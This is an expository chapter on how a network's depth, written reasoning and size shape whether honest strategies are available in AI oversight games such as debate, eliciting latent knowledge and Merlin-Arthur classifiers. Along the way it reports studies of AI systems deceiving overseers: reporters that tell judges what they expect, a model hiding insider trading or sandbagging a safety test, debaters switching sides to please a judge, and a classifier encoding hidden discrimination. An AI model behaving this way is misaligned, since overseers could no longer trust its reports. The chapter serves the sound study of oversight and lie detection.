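A network's depth, or number of layers, limits how many operations it can perform in sequence. Large language models are transformers, which turn each token of a text into a list of numbers and then update all the lists together, layer by layer. In each layer, attention lets each list take in information from other lists, and a small network then processes each list separately. A layer can perform a huge number of operations at once, but an operation that needs the result of another must happen in a later layer.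 The number of layers is the same whether the input is a ten-word question or a ten-thousand-word transcript.

Written reasoning, or chain of thought, loosens this limit. The network produces one token in each pass through its layers, adds it to the text and takes the longer text as input on the next pass. The first layer can then use anything already written, so the number of dependent operations can grow with the number of tokens.

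### What a single pass can compute

Researchers describe the power of a single pass by comparing it with circuits made of simple gates with yes-or-no inputs and outputs. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) surveys the results. The most important class of problems here is TC⁰. Its circuits may use AND, OR and NOT gates, plus majority gates, which output yes when more than half of their inputs are yes. Each gate can have any number of inputs, and the number of gates may grow polynomially with the length of the input, but the longest path through the circuit can't grow with the input.

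TC⁰ contains the problems that a very large group of clerks could solve in a fixed number of rounds, if each clerk could read any number of earlier notes but answer only one simple question about them. Some of the checks in earlier examples are in TC⁰. A single majority gate can compute whether most of 99 papers support a conclusion. Multiplication is also in TC⁰, so Bob wouldn't need written reasoning to see that 13 × 31 isn't 391.

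A transformer with a fixed number of layers that answers in a single pass can solve only problems in TC⁰. This assumes it stores each number with about log *n* bits for an input of *n* tokens, roughly enough to count the tokens. The proof builds a small circuit for each operation in a layer and joins the circuits. Each layer adds a fixed amount of depth, and the circuits need majority gates because attention averages over many positions. If the number of bits is fixed instead, the transformer can solve only problems in AC⁰, a smaller class whose circuits have no majority gates, so on long enough inputs it can't always tell which side has more votes.

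### Following a chain of dependent steps

Suppose a warehouse log lists 1,000 rearrangements of five boxes on five shelves, and Alice is asked which shelf now holds the box with a contract in it. To lie, she only has to name a shelf. The obvious way to answer honestly is to follow the box from entry to entry, and each step depends on the one before.

Combining rearrangements of five objects is a standard example of a task that probably lies outside TC⁰. This depends on the unproven conjecture that TC⁰ is smaller than the class NC¹. Kolaitis and Sengupta note that it is still open whether TC⁰ is smaller even than P. If the conjecture is true, no transformer with a fixed number of layers can answer such questions correctly in a single pass for logs of every length, so the policy class contains the lie but not the honest answer.

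Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, trained shallow transformers on this task with freshly generated examples. Without written steps, accuracy was mostly around 20%, no better than picking one of the five positions at random. With written steps, the transformers did well. To check whether this improvement came only from having the intermediate results in the training data, they trained other transformers to predict the same results without writing them down and rereading them. These did much worse, so the advantage came mainly from the extra steps of computation.

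Suppose a debate protocol makes Alice write down where the box is after every log entry, as doubly-efficient debate would. Bob can then check all 1,000 lines at once, because each line needs only a comparison with the line before it and the matching log entry. A final gate outputs whether any comparison failed. A single pass can therefore check a complete transcript, though it probably can't produce one. If Alice states only the final or halfway position, Bob has to follow the box himself and needs written reasoning of his own.

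The honest Alice always needs to write out her reasoning. At one token per entry, she would write 1,000 tokens, which is more than the limit of 768 in the study by Wells and colleagues, though a deeper network could cover several entries with each token. A tight limit on reasoning can make the honest strategy impossible to express, even when a dishonest one fits easily within it.

### What written reasoning adds

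Merrill and Sabharwal prove in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023) that an idealised transformer can imitate *t* steps of an ordinary computer program by writing roughly *t* tokens of reasoning. They also prove that, with *t* tokens and an input of length *n*, a transformer can't solve any problem that needs much more than *t*² + *n*² steps.

| Written steps for an input of length *n* | What an idealised transformer can compute |
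|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| About log *n* | At most, problems that need very little memory (proportional to log *n*) |
| About *n* | Anything a finite automaton can compute, including where the box is |
| About *n*² | Whether a chain of links connects two points in a network |
| Any polynomial number | Exactly the problems in P |

The fourth row applies to arguments. If each premise has the form "A implies B", a conclusion follows from an assumption exactly when a chain of implications connects them. According to *Let Me Think!* (2025), the limits on single passes are evidence that a transformer of fixed depth can't directly determine whether such a chain exists. The paper also argues that one long chain of thought can be worth exponentially many short ones. Repeating a short debate many times, as in the sampling protocol of Li, Xun and colleagues, increases the chance of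 catching a lie but doesn't give either player a longer chain of reasoning.

The last row implies a limit on the original debate theorem. Optimal play in Irving and colleagues' version can require solving any problem in PSPACE. Unless PSPACE equals P, no transformer that writes a polynomial number of tokens can play that strategy on every question. Doubly-efficient debate requires much less of honest players, who need only slightly more steps than the computation under debate.

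Li, Liu and colleagues prove that a transformer of fixed depth can compute the output of any circuit with *T* gates by writing *T* tokens, one for each gate. At each position, the transformer looks up which gate comes next and which two earlier results feed into it. Attention fetches those two results, a small network inside the transformer combines them, and the output becomes the next token.

The same paper explains why a handful of tokens adds so little. Suppose the network may write only 20 tokens, each a 0 or a 1. There are about a million possible sequences, so a circuit could try them all in parallel and keep the one in which every token is what the network would have written. This replaces twenty dependent steps with a fixed number of rounds that use many more gates. With 1,000 tokens, there are far too many sequences to try this way.

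Filler text does not replace written reasoning either. In an earlier experiment that Li, Liu and colleagues discuss, a model that wrote only a row of dots did no better than one that answered immediately. *Revisiting Padded Transformer Expressivity* (Svete, Merrill and colleagues, 2026) shows that, in theory, filler lets a network do more computation in parallel, but not more steps that depend on earlier ones. Once there is enough filler, depth and numerical precision determine what the network can compute, and making it wider adds nothing.

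Repeating the same layers several times before producing a token adds steps that each depend on the one before. *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (2025) cites a proof that this can match any deterministic written reasoning in the same number of rounds. A debater built this way might be able to follow the box, but the judge would have no written reasoning to read.

### A few more layers

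Fixed depth is less restrictive than it sounds, because the network doesn't have to follow the 1,000 rearrangements one at a time. It can combine entries 1 and 2, 3 and 4, and so on, all at once, which leaves 500 rearrangements that each cover two entries. Ten rounds of this reduce the whole log to a single rearrangement.

*A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2025) uses this kind of halving to calculate how long an input a given network can handle. With 32 layers, as in some smaller language models, a transformer can track a finite automaton over inputs of up to 107 symbols. With 80 layers, it can handle up to 440,000. Each doubling of the input therefore requires about four more layers, and the warehouse log would need about 45. Deciding whether a chain of links connects two points takes fewer layers, with 32 enough for 128 points and 80 enough for 2.1 billion.

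Width is a poor replacement for these layers, because a network of fixed depth could handle the same tasks only if its width grew faster than any polynomial in the input length, assuming the usual conjectures. So two networks with the same number of weights can have quite different policy classes, and the shallower one may be unable to play honestly where the deeper one can. In Merrill and Sabharwal's experiments, the depth networks needed to *learn* to track automata closely matched the theory.

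The TC⁰ limit is therefore unlikely to constrain a large modern model on a short chain of simple steps. It is more likely to do so when the transcript is long or when each step is a hard judgment that uses many layers.

### Where real models depart from the theorems

The constructions behind these results use idealised attention, which gives weight only to the highest-scoring positions. Real transformers use softmax attention, which gives every position at least a little weight, and they round numbers to 16 bits or fewer. With many tokens, the small weights and rounding errors can add up. Brösamle and Eckstein (2026) argue in *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought* that rounding can break some earlier constructions on fairly short texts, even with 32-bit numbers.

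The paper gives a construction that still works with softmax attention and rounding, and whose depth and width grow with the logarithm of the number of steps. With this construction, a common 16-bit format is precise enough for texts of up to about 10³⁸ tokens. The paper also analyses models that stop from time to time, summarise their work and continue from the summary alone. The amount of text such a model has to read at any moment depends on how much memory the computation needs, rather than how long it runs.

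Brösamle and Eckstein tested this by training small transformers to imitate a search procedure for Sudoku. Models that used summaries reliably solved very hard puzzles. Models of the same size that kept all their working in one text failed once that text passed a certain length. Larger models could handle longer texts, but switching from 16-bit to 32-bit numbers made almost no difference. Older theory implied that more precision would help, so the more realistic assumptions led to better predictions in this case.

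The proof by Li, Liu and colleagues allows a different network for each input length and stores the description of the circuit in the signals that mark each position. A circuit with a million gates needs a million of these signals. In this construction, long reasoning makes up for missing layers, but the network still has to store the whole circuit.

These theorems also concern one task at a time, and they don't guarantee that the separate constructions fit together in one network. A construction also doesn't show that training will find it. Brösamle and Eckstein point out that transformers are hard to train on some automata they can represent.

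The limits are also idealised, because they apply to networks that must be right on every input, including the hardest. A network could fail that standard and still correctly answer nearly all the questions people ask.

### Two ways to answer a question

A network that has worked out the truth still needs some capacity to report it. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, a report from the Alignment Research Center, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) ask whether telling the truth might take more capacity than telling people what they would believe anyway.

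"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" describes a hypothetical AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. Its predictor forecasts what the vault's cameras will show, and its reporter reads the predictor's internal state to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still there. Suppose a thief takes the diamond and leaves a photograph of it in front of a camera. The predictor's internal state may represent the theft, because the theft explains what that camera will show.

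The reporter could work in two ways. A *direct translator* finds whatever in the predictor's state corresponds to the diamond and reports that the diamond is gone. A *human simulator* works out what a person watching the video would conclude and reports that the diamond is there. Developers can train the reporter only on questions whose answers people can establish, and both kinds of reporter answer those questions the same way, so training does not favor the translator.

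One could try to break the tie by penalising larger reporters. The human simulator needs a model of how people draw conclusions, which seems likely to be large, whereas the translator only has to look up an answer the predictor has already computed.

Christiano, Cotra and Xu object that this advantage may not last as predictors grow. The simulator can stay about the same size because people stay the same. But a bigger predictor may represent the world in concepts less like ours, and translating them could take more weights. If the simulator has *h* weights, and the translator has *t*(*N*) weights when the predictor has *N*, a size penalty favours honesty only while *t*(*N*) < *h*. As a made-up example, if the simulator takes 50 million weights and the translator takes one weight for every thousand in the predictor, the penalty selects the translator for predictors below 50 billion weights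 and the simulator for larger ones.

They raise a similar problem for penalties on computing time. A translator can reuse inferences the predictor has already made, so it should be faster than a simulator that has to repeat a person's reasoning. But if the predictor is complex enough, the translation alone might take longer than the simulation.

Neither argument shows that the simulator *will* be smaller. Christiano, Cotra and Xu want a training method that works in the worst case, so they look for any plausible case in which a method would fail. The translator might never grow much if large networks keep using concepts that people share. But a language model learns to predict what people write, so it probably already contains a good model of what they believe. The simulator could reuse that model, which would make *h* tiny too.

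An oversight game further favors a policy that predicts the judge over one that translates, because Alice's reward comes from the judge's verdict, and predicting the judge earns more when the judge would be wrong. Bob is supposed to correct this by pointing out the photograph. But if the translator doesn't fit in Alice's policy class, Bob can't make her use it. And if Bob has the same weights, he may be unable to translate either, in which case neither of them would tell the judge about the theft.

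### The cost of keeping a lie consistent

One argument on the other side is that lying should take extra capacity, because a liar has to keep its answers consistent. If the diamond is gone, a truthful reporter can answer every question about the vault from the same internal state. A liar has to track what would be true if the diamond were still there, such as its weight on the pressure sensor, and avoid contradicting anything the judge can check. Cross-examination in debate relies on much the same idea.

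AISI lists as an untested hypothesis that truthful explanations form smaller and more self-consistent sets than deceptive ones. If so, giving debaters more rules to check each other's arguments against should rule out false arguments faster than true ones. Suppose an argument consists of 20 yes-or-no claims, and only one of the roughly one million possible combinations is true. If each new rule eliminates half of the remaining false combinations and never the true one, about one false combination is left after 20 rules.

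The weak point is the assumption that the rules eliminate falsehoods at random. The human simulator's falsehoods follow a pattern, since it describes the world as a person would picture it after watching the video. That picture is mostly coherent because people try to keep their beliefs coherent. A false combination built this way could satisfy every rule that people would think to write. It may also take little of the network's capacity to maintain. "The diamond is there and nothing happened" describes an ordinary day at the vault, which is probably easier to model than a theft.

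So keeping a lie consistent should take the most capacity when the lie conflicts with what the judge can observe, and the least when the judge already finds it natural. Bob can increase the capacity needed by asking about details that differ between the ordinary day and the theft, if he can find them.

### Reading the truth from activations

Experiments with probes indicate more directly how much of a network's capacity truthful reporting needs. A linear probe multiplies each of the network's activations at some layer by a weight, adds up the results and compares the total with a threshold. If this simple calculation can separate true statements from false ones, translating the network's internal state into "true" or "false" can't be very complicated, at least for those statements.

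Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, trained probes on simple factual statements, such as statements about which country a city is in. Probes trained on one kind of statement often worked on other kinds. Shifting a model's activations along the direction a probe had found could also make the model treat false statements as true, and true ones as false. This suggests that the model uses the information the probe found.

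Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes*, studied more realistic lies. They trained probes on Llama-3.3-70B, partly by giving it contrasting instructions to be honest or deceptive, and tested the probes on cases where the model hid insider trading or deliberately did badly on a safety test. With a threshold that wrongly flagged 1% of ordinary conversations, their probe caught between 95% and 99% of the deceptive responses. They still consider this performance too weak for a robust defence. The model's activations at one layer are a list of 8,192 numbers, so a probe has about a ten-millionth as many weights as the model.

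*Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (Mallen, Brumley and colleagues, 2023) reports the experiment closest to the diamond problem. It trained models to make systematic errors whenever a particular name appeared in the prompt, then looked for the correct answer in their activations. The best probe recovered 89% of the difference in performance between truthful and untruthful contexts, and 75% when the test questions were harder than those used to train it. A developer who can label only easy questions could therefore still recover much of what the model knows about hard ones, though less than on easy ones.

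Researchers have also found many cases where lie detection fails. Levinstein and Herrmann, in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (2023), found that probes trained on plain statements could fail when "not" was added to those statements. *Liars' Bench* (2025) tested several lie detection methods on a wider range of examples and found that they systematically missed some kinds of lies, especially when the conversation alone didn't reveal whether the model had lied.

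In *Challenges with Unsupervised LLM Knowledge Discovery*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) studied methods that look for truth in a model's activations without labelled examples. When a prompt included a fictional character's opinion, these methods often found that opinion instead of the correct answer. Somebody's belief can be just as easy to read from the activations as the truth.

A small probe for truth shows that the translator can be small, but the simulator may be equally small, which weakens the evidence from probes against Christiano, Cotra and Xu. Experiments can hardly distinguish the two on simple facts that people already know. The disagreement is about questions that people can't answer, where nobody has labels to check a probe against.

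Probes also can't recover an answer that the network never computed. In the earlier example, Alice's network tried divisors of 391 only up to 13, so no probe could find the factor 17 in its activations, although one might reveal that Alice was guessing. The success of probes is therefore evidence that *reporting* an answer takes little capacity, but it isn't evidence about how much capacity it takes to find the answer or defend it to a judge.

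### Debaters arguing against their own positions

In debate, reward comes from defending an answer. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, tested whether language models argue better for a position they would give anyway. They used moral dilemmas and contested opinions, which have no agreed answer, to separate arguing against one's own position from arguing for something false.

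Four models (o3, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash) answered each of 300 questions five times, and a model's most common answer was taken as its prior belief. The questions were then reworded, and any on which at least one model changed its answer were dropped, leaving 145. Every model debated every other on both sides of each question, with each debater taking three turns of about 200 words. Claude 3.5 Haiku, a weaker model, was the judge. There was no training, so the results describe what these models could already do.

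Carro and colleagues scored persuasiveness with Elo ratings, the system used in chess. A 200-point lead means the stronger player should win about 76% of the time. When both debaters wrote their arguments at the same time, the overall ratings were 110.7 for o3, 12.9 for Claude Sonnet 4, −35.3 for GPT-4o and −88.3 for Gemini 2.0 Flash. All four models had higher ratings when they argued for their own position than against it. The same was true in consultancy, where a model answers the judge's questions without an opponent.

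Carro and colleagues take this as support for the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie, but another of their results counts against it. They gave GPT-5-chat pairs of arguments on the same question, both written by one model, with one argument for that model's own position and one against it. GPT-5-chat more often preferred the argument against the model's own position. It rated those arguments as more relevant, clearer and better supported by evidence, and all three differences were highly significant.

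One suggestion is that lying takes more effort than honesty and so produces longer, more elaborate arguments that seem better, as it sometimes does in people. It is uncertain whether this also happens in AI systems.

The judge's own opinions are a simpler explanation. In the simultaneous debates, the judge gave the same answer to a given question 84.5% of the time on average, whichever debater argued for it. Carro and colleagues conclude that its prior beliefs probably played a substantial part. Most models would also give the same answer to many of the questions, such as whether a personal trainer should invent extra qualifications. If the judge agreed with the debaters on these, a model arguing for its own position would usually be on the side the judge already favoured. It could then win more often with worse arguments, which is what Carro and colleagues found.

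Carro and colleagues let the models choose which side to take before some debates. When they described the judge as likely to disagree with a model's prior answer, the model often switched to the side the judge would prefer. Models switched much less without a description. Choosing a side to suit the judge is close to what a human simulator would do. Having an opponent didn't reliably prevent switching. Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash switched more often in consultancy, where they had no opponent, but the two OpenAI models switched more often in debate.

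The study gives only weak evidence about capacity. If arguing against one's own position took more capacity, doing so should hurt weaker models more. In the simultaneous debates, the two weakest models, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, were indeed hurt most. But when debaters took turns, the gap was small for both Gemini and the strongest model, o3, and Carro and colleagues concluded that the gap didn't depend directly on overall persuasiveness. The four models also come from three companies and differ in much more than size. A cleaner test would use one family of models at several sizes, on questions with known answers, and measure whether the advantage of arguing honestly grows or shrinks as the models get smaller.

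## How capacity gaps change which strategy is best

A capacity gap is a difference in capacity between two players. Enlarging only one network in an oversight game can reverse which strategy is best, even though enlarging all of them may not change it. In debate, it matters whether Alice is stronger than Bob, because Bob may be unable to answer her lies. It also matters how far both debaters exceed the judge, because the verdict can depend only on what the judge takes in. The gap between critic and judge determines whether the judge can tell a real flaw from an invented one.

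### What a small judge can't detect

A judge with few parameters has blind spots that more training data won't remove. Arora, Ge and colleagues (2017), in *Generalization and Equilibrium in Generative Adversarial Nets (GANs)*, proved a result of this kind for GANs, in which a generator network produces images and a discriminator network tries to distinguish them from real ones. Suppose the generator has only memorised *m* real photographs of faces and outputs one at random. Real faces vary endlessly, but this generator can produce only *m* of them. If the discriminator has *p* parameters, it can hardly notice once *m* reaches about

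*p*/*ε*²,

ignoring constants and logarithms. Whatever its weights, its average score for the generator's images is then almost certain to be within *ε* of its average score for real ones. For a million-parameter discriminator and an *ε* of 0.1, a hundred million memorised faces are enough.

The proof works by counting discriminators. For a single discriminator, the chance that its average over *m* random photographs differs from its average over all faces by more than *ε* shrinks exponentially with *mε*². As in the theorem of Gidel and colleagues, a finite grid of weight settings can stand in for the whole class, and the grid's size grows roughly exponentially with *p*. Once *mε*² is somewhat larger than *p*, there is almost no chance that any discriminator on the grid has an error larger than *ε*. More real photographs wouldn't help the discriminator, because the number of different tests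 it can represent stays the same.

A bigger discriminator can represent more tests, but it may generalize less well from its training examples. According to *On the Discrimination-Generalization Tradeoff in GANs* (2017), a small enough class of discriminators guarantees that results on the training examples carry over to new ones, however large the generator is. A developer who enlarges the judge may therefore need many more labelled examples before trusting its verdicts.

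Like a discriminator, a judge in debate can apply only a limited range of tests, and a policy might pass them all without being what the developer wanted. But every photograph in the example is real and the generator's fault is a lack of variety, so the theorem doesn't show that small judges accept false answers. Alice also can't choose her questions, and an argument she has memorised may not fit the question she gets. In another respect, the theorem gives too favourable a picture of judges. A discriminator trains against the generator, whereas the judge used by Kenton and colleagues was frozen, which let the solver learn that judge's particular mistakes.

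The main difference between a discriminator and a judge in debate is that the judge also hears a critic. Suppose the critic, Bob, could search the generator's output and show the judge any two images. If the generator had memorised a hundred million faces, Bob would have an even chance of finding a repeat after about 12,000 draws, for the same reason that two people in a group of 23 probably share a birthday. He would have reduced a fault in the whole distribution, which no million-parameter discriminator could reliably detect, to a comparison of two images that even a tiny judge could make. When a critic can do this for lies, honesty still benefits even if the debaters are far more capable than the judge.

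### A judge who can hear only so much

The case for the truth is sometimes too long to fit in a debate. In *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, Kovařík and Carey (2019) study debates in which both debaters know everything and play perfectly, but the judge hears only 2*N* pieces of evidence, *N* from each side. They model the world as a long list of features, and each argument reveals one of them. Debaters don't lie about features, since the judge could check one and punish the lie, so they can mislead only through what they choose to reveal. The judge updates correctly on each fact but ignores why a debater might have chosen it. A debater does well if its answer is closer than its opponent's to the judge's final belief.

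One of their examples is a question whose answer is yes only if every one of *K* features is present, such as whether a machine works when it needs all 20 of its parts to work. The judge starts by giving each part an even chance of working, and each debater can reveal ten facts. Suppose every part does work. One debater reveals ten working parts, while the other reveals only irrelevant facts. Ten parts remain unknown, so the judge concludes that the machine has a 1 in 1,024 chance of working. Both debaters can foresee this, so the best answer for either of them to give at the start is that the machine almost certainly doesn't work.

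More capable debaters wouldn't help, because these already play perfectly, but letting the judge hear more would. If each debater could reveal 20 facts, either could show that every part works, and the true answer would be best. Kovařík and Carey prove that this holds in general when *N*, the number of facts each debater can reveal, is at least the number of features the answer depends on. If the answer depends on even one more feature than *N*, the result can be as wrong as possible.

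A limited judge can also go wrong when each side has some good evidence, because each debater presents its strongest pieces. Suppose the judge starts undecided about a claim that has two pieces of evidence for it, each of strength 3, and eight against it, each of strength 1. If the pieces are independent and strength is measured in log-odds (the logarithm of the odds), the strengths add up, and all ten pieces together make the claim about 12% likely. A judge who hears only two pieces from each side counts 6 for and 2 against, and ends up 98% sure that the claim is true.

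Kovařík and Carey suggest detecting failures by reversing the order in which the debaters speak. If their payoffs change a lot, the debate is probably far from the truth. But the debate about the machine would pass this test, because the judge reaches the same badly wrong conclusion in either order.

As they acknowledge, their model leaves out high-level claims that an opponent can refute briefly, which make real debates more efficient. For example, Alice could claim that all 20 parts work and challenge Bob to name one that doesn't. If he can't, the judge has learned a lot from one exchange. The machine example therefore shows how much debate depends on such claims, not that a judge with limited patience will usually be misled.

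### A critic the judge can't follow

Once Alice makes high-level claims, whether honesty is her best strategy depends on how the critic responds to them. The earlier worked example assumed that the critic catches a share *c* of bluffs and never harms an honest answer. If the critic also persuades the judge to reject a share *g* of honest answers, honesty earns 1 − *g* and a bluff earns 1 − *c*, so the honesty margin is *c* − *g*.

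A more capable critic may defeat a larger share of both bluffs (*c*) and honest answers (*g*). If *c* rises from 30% to 90% and *g* rises from 0 to 10%, the margin between them grows from 30 to 80 percentage points. But if the critic becomes so persuasive that it defeats 98% of bluffs and 96% of honest answers, the margin shrinks to 2 points, and Alice has almost no reason to be honest. The long-winded critics in the early runs of Kenton and colleagues may have been close to this point. A wider capability gap between critic and judge favours honesty only while the judge can still check what the critic points to.

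An objection can do harm even if it is true and Alice has a complete answer to it. Kovařík and Carey describe a stalling tactic in which a player reveals an unlikely problem that would ruin the opponent's case unless the opponent reveals an equally unlikely fix. Suppose Alice needs six facts to establish her answer and has time to present ten. If Bob knows five such problems, she needs 11 facts, one more than she can present. Some problems may take several replies to fix, which makes stalling even easier. Finding the problems takes knowledge, so a stronger critic is also better at stalling. A longer debate helps only if Bob runs out of problems before the judge loses patience.

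### When one debater is stronger

Kovařík and Carey expect that stronger debaters will sometimes win even when the situation favours their opponent. A capacity gap between debaters then favours the stronger one, whether it is honest or lying. Developers can't fix this by making the honest player stronger, because they don't know in advance which player will be honest.

Wäldchen, Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability Guarantees with Merlin-Arthur Classifiers*, calculate how much relative strength matters in a related game. Arthur has to sort images into two classes but sees only a small part of each image. Merlin chooses a part that will lead Arthur to the correct class, and Morgana chooses one that will lead him to the wrong class. Arthur doesn't know who chose the part, and he may answer "Don't know!"

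Merlin is helpful, but he is rewarded for Arthur's accuracy, not for showing him good evidence. Suppose all pictures of boats and islands contain both sea and sky. Merlin could send the sea for boats and the sky for islands. Arthur would learn this code and classify every picture correctly, although neither sea nor sky indicates the class. Morgana can break the code by sending the sky from a picture of a boat. Arthur then does better to answer "Don't know!" when he sees only sea or sky, and Merlin has to send something that distinguishes the classes, such as a mast.

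This works only if Morgana is good enough to find the sky. Wäldchen and colleagues measure the quality of Merlin's evidence by its precision, *P*. This is the chance that another random image containing the part he sent belongs to the same class. They prove that

*P* ≥ 1 − *ε*<sub>c</sub> − (*κε*<sub>s</sub>/*α*) / (1 − *ε*<sub>c</sub> + *κε*<sub>s</sub>/(*αB*)).

The quantities on the right are as follows:

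- *ε*<sub>c</sub> limits how often Arthur fails to name the correct class when Merlin chooses the part.
- *ε*<sub>s</sub> limits how often Morgana gets him to name the wrong one.
- *α* is Morgana's success rate relative to Merlin's, counting only images that contain a part Merlin could have used to convince Arthur.
- *B* is the size of the larger class divided by the size of the smaller one.
- *κ* measures a quirk of the data, in which a set of features is spread over many images in one class but crowded into a few in the other. Merlin could use such features as a code, and Morgana could exploit it only on those few images.

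If both error rates are 5%, the classes are equally large and *κ* is 1, the guarantee depends on *α* like this:

| Morgana's success relative to Merlin's (*α*) | Guaranteed precision |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 |
| 0.1 | 0.61 |
| 0.01 | 0.11 |

An uninformative part has a precision of 0.5, so the guarantee is useless once *α* falls below about 1/15. The same happens if *κ* is large, because only the ratio of *κ* to *α* matters. Wäldchen and colleagues can't currently confirm that a data set has a small *κ*, and *Neural Concept Verifier* (2025), which builds on their method, also has to assume that *κ* is small.

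The boat example shows how a weak deceiver creates false confidence. Suppose Merlin uses his code and Morgana searches so poorly that she fools Arthur on only 1% of images, which makes Arthur look 99% safe. A developer who assumed that Morgana was as capable as Merlin would calculate a guaranteed precision of 0.99. But *α* is actually 0.01, so the guarantee is only 0.5, the same precision as uninformative evidence. In this game, strengthening the deceptive player makes the guarantee more trustworthy because she tests whether Arthur's rules are sound, though Arthur may have to answer "Don't know!" more often.

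A developer can't easily measure *α*, but Wäldchen and colleagues argue that it should be large if Morgana's algorithm is at least as powerful as Merlin's, since she only has to find the kinds of parts he finds. This isn't certain, because the rest of the image can make the same part harder to find, and they construct a case where it does. In their experiments on handwritten digits, the measured precision was always above the bound calculated with *κ* and *α* ignored as small constants. The bound was tightest when Merlin and Morgana used the same method, and very loose when Merlin could send only a few pixels.

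Wäldchen and colleagues also trained Arthur, the classifier, on census data to accept only men, while penalising Merlin for revealing a person's sex. Merlin could send one fact about each person. When training ignored Morgana, Merlin hid the discrimination by sending education for men and working hours for women. When training required Arthur to resist Morgana, Merlin either revealed the person's sex or, under a heavier penalty, kept it hidden while Arthur's accuracy fell to 45%. An auditor could use a Morgana to inspect a company's hiring system in this way, but they point out that the audit would depend on whether the auditor's Morgana was as powerful as the company's Merlin.

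The guarantee doesn't carry over directly to debate, where Arthur sees evidence from both players at once. In a counterexample by Wäldchen and colleagues, the data are pairs of numbers. The pair (3, 4) belongs to one class and (3, 2) to the other, so a 3 alone doesn't reveal the class. If Merlin always reveals the smaller number, Arthur can infer from a 3 that the pair is (3, 4), and nothing Morgana truthfully adds will mislead him. Arthur reaches the right verdict, which may be enough for some people, but he has again relied on a code with Merlin, and a person reading the transcript wouldn't find any evidence for his conclusion.

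### How large the gap has to be

A larger player's advantage can be too small to matter. In *Repeated Games with Finite Automata*, Ben-Porath (1991) asks how much larger one automaton must be to exploit another in an endlessly repeated zero-sum game. In matching pennies, a simple example, Alice and Bob each show heads or tails every round. Bob wins 1 from Alice if the coins match and loses 1 to her if they don't. If neither can predict the other, they break even on average. If Bob could predict Alice perfectly, he would win every round.

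Suppose Alice's automaton has *n* states and Bob's has *Q*(*n*), which is at least *n*. Ben-Porath proves that Bob's advantage disappears as *n* grows if

ln *Q*(*n*)/*n* → 0.

This is true of any polynomial, so even *n*¹⁰⁰ states would not be enough once *n* is large.

Alice defends herself by picking a random sequence of *n* moves before the game and repeating it forever, which takes only *n* states. Bob sees the sequence repeatedly, but he can use only what his current state stores. From any one state, his automaton responds in a fixed way to Alice's next *n* moves, and the chance that this response does noticeably better than guessing against a random sequence shrinks exponentially with *n*. Bob has only *Q*(*n*) states, so unless *Q*(*n*) also grows exponentially, it is very unlikely that any of them will do well against Alice's sequence. The argument counts Bob's states much as Arora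 and colleagues count discriminators.

If Bob's automaton is large enough, Alice's defence fails. Ben-Porath describes an automaton that identifies Alice's from her moves, then plays the best reply to it forever. It needs a branch for every automaton she might have, so it has more than 10⁵⁹ states when *n* is 20. Neyman and Spencer (2008), in *Complexity and Effective Prediction*, prove that far fewer states are enough. For large *n*, the threshold for near-perfect prediction in matching pennies is close to 2<sup>*n*</sup>, which for *n* = 20 would be about a million.

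This is encouraging for small players who can randomise. The random checks in Li and colleagues' protocol protect a small critic in a similar way, because Alice can't predict which claim Bob will pick. But both players in matching pennies have the same two moves, so extra states help only with prediction. In a debate, a larger player may also have arguments that the smaller one can't make, and randomising can't make up for that, as the matrix game without supported truth showed.

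### More capable by which measure?

The size of a capacity gap depends on the units. If Alice is an automaton with 20 states and Bob is one with a million, Bob is 50,000 times larger measured in states. Recording the current state takes a little over 4 bits of memory for Alice and about 20 for Bob, so he is only about five times larger measured in bits.

Different measures can also disagree about which player is larger. Ben-Porath contrasts the number of states with another measure, recall, which is the number of recent rounds that a strategy takes into account. He notes that some intuitively simple strategies are infinitely complex when measured by recall. Compare these two rules for matching pennies:

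| Rule | States needed | Rounds of recall needed |
|---|---|---|
| Copy the opponent's move from ten rounds ago | 1,024 | 10 |
| If the opponent opened with heads, answer each later tails with tails; otherwise play heads | 4 | No finite number is enough |

The copying rule needs a separate state for every possible sequence of the opponent's last ten moves. The rule about the opening needs only a few states, but it can depend on something that happened a million rounds ago. If Alice can use any rule with ten rounds of recall and Bob can use any rule with 100 states, only Alice can copy and only Bob can respond to the opening, so neither is simply more capable than the other.

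A language model that reads only the latest part of a transcript is like a player with limited recall, and one that keeps a short running summary is like a small automaton. In a long debate, a critic with limited recall could miss a contradiction with Alice's opening claim, while a critic with a short summary might catch it but lose track of the figures she gave a page earlier.

UK AISI lists how to model "more capable" as an open problem for cases where weaker AI systems help supervise stronger ones. It also asks whether some ways of modelling it would make this supervision harder or even impossible. How capability is modelled already matters when a developer picks a critic, because a small network that writes out each step may track the box in the warehouse log better than a much larger one that must answer in a single pass.

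## Experiments with debaters, critics and judges of different strength

To test directly whether small networks lack honest strategies, researchers would train networks of several sizes on the same oversight game, keep the critic and judge fixed, and measure whether dishonesty rises as the networks shrink. None of the main debate experiments does this. Most keep the debaters the same and change the judge, so they provide more evidence about how weak judges go wrong than about what a debater can't express. A few results concern the debaters' limits, mostly because the experimenters restricted how much a debater could write or reason.

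### Before 2026

In the 2018 experiment with handwritten digits, Irving and colleagues weakened only the judge. The debaters were search procedures, so network capacity did not limit their play.

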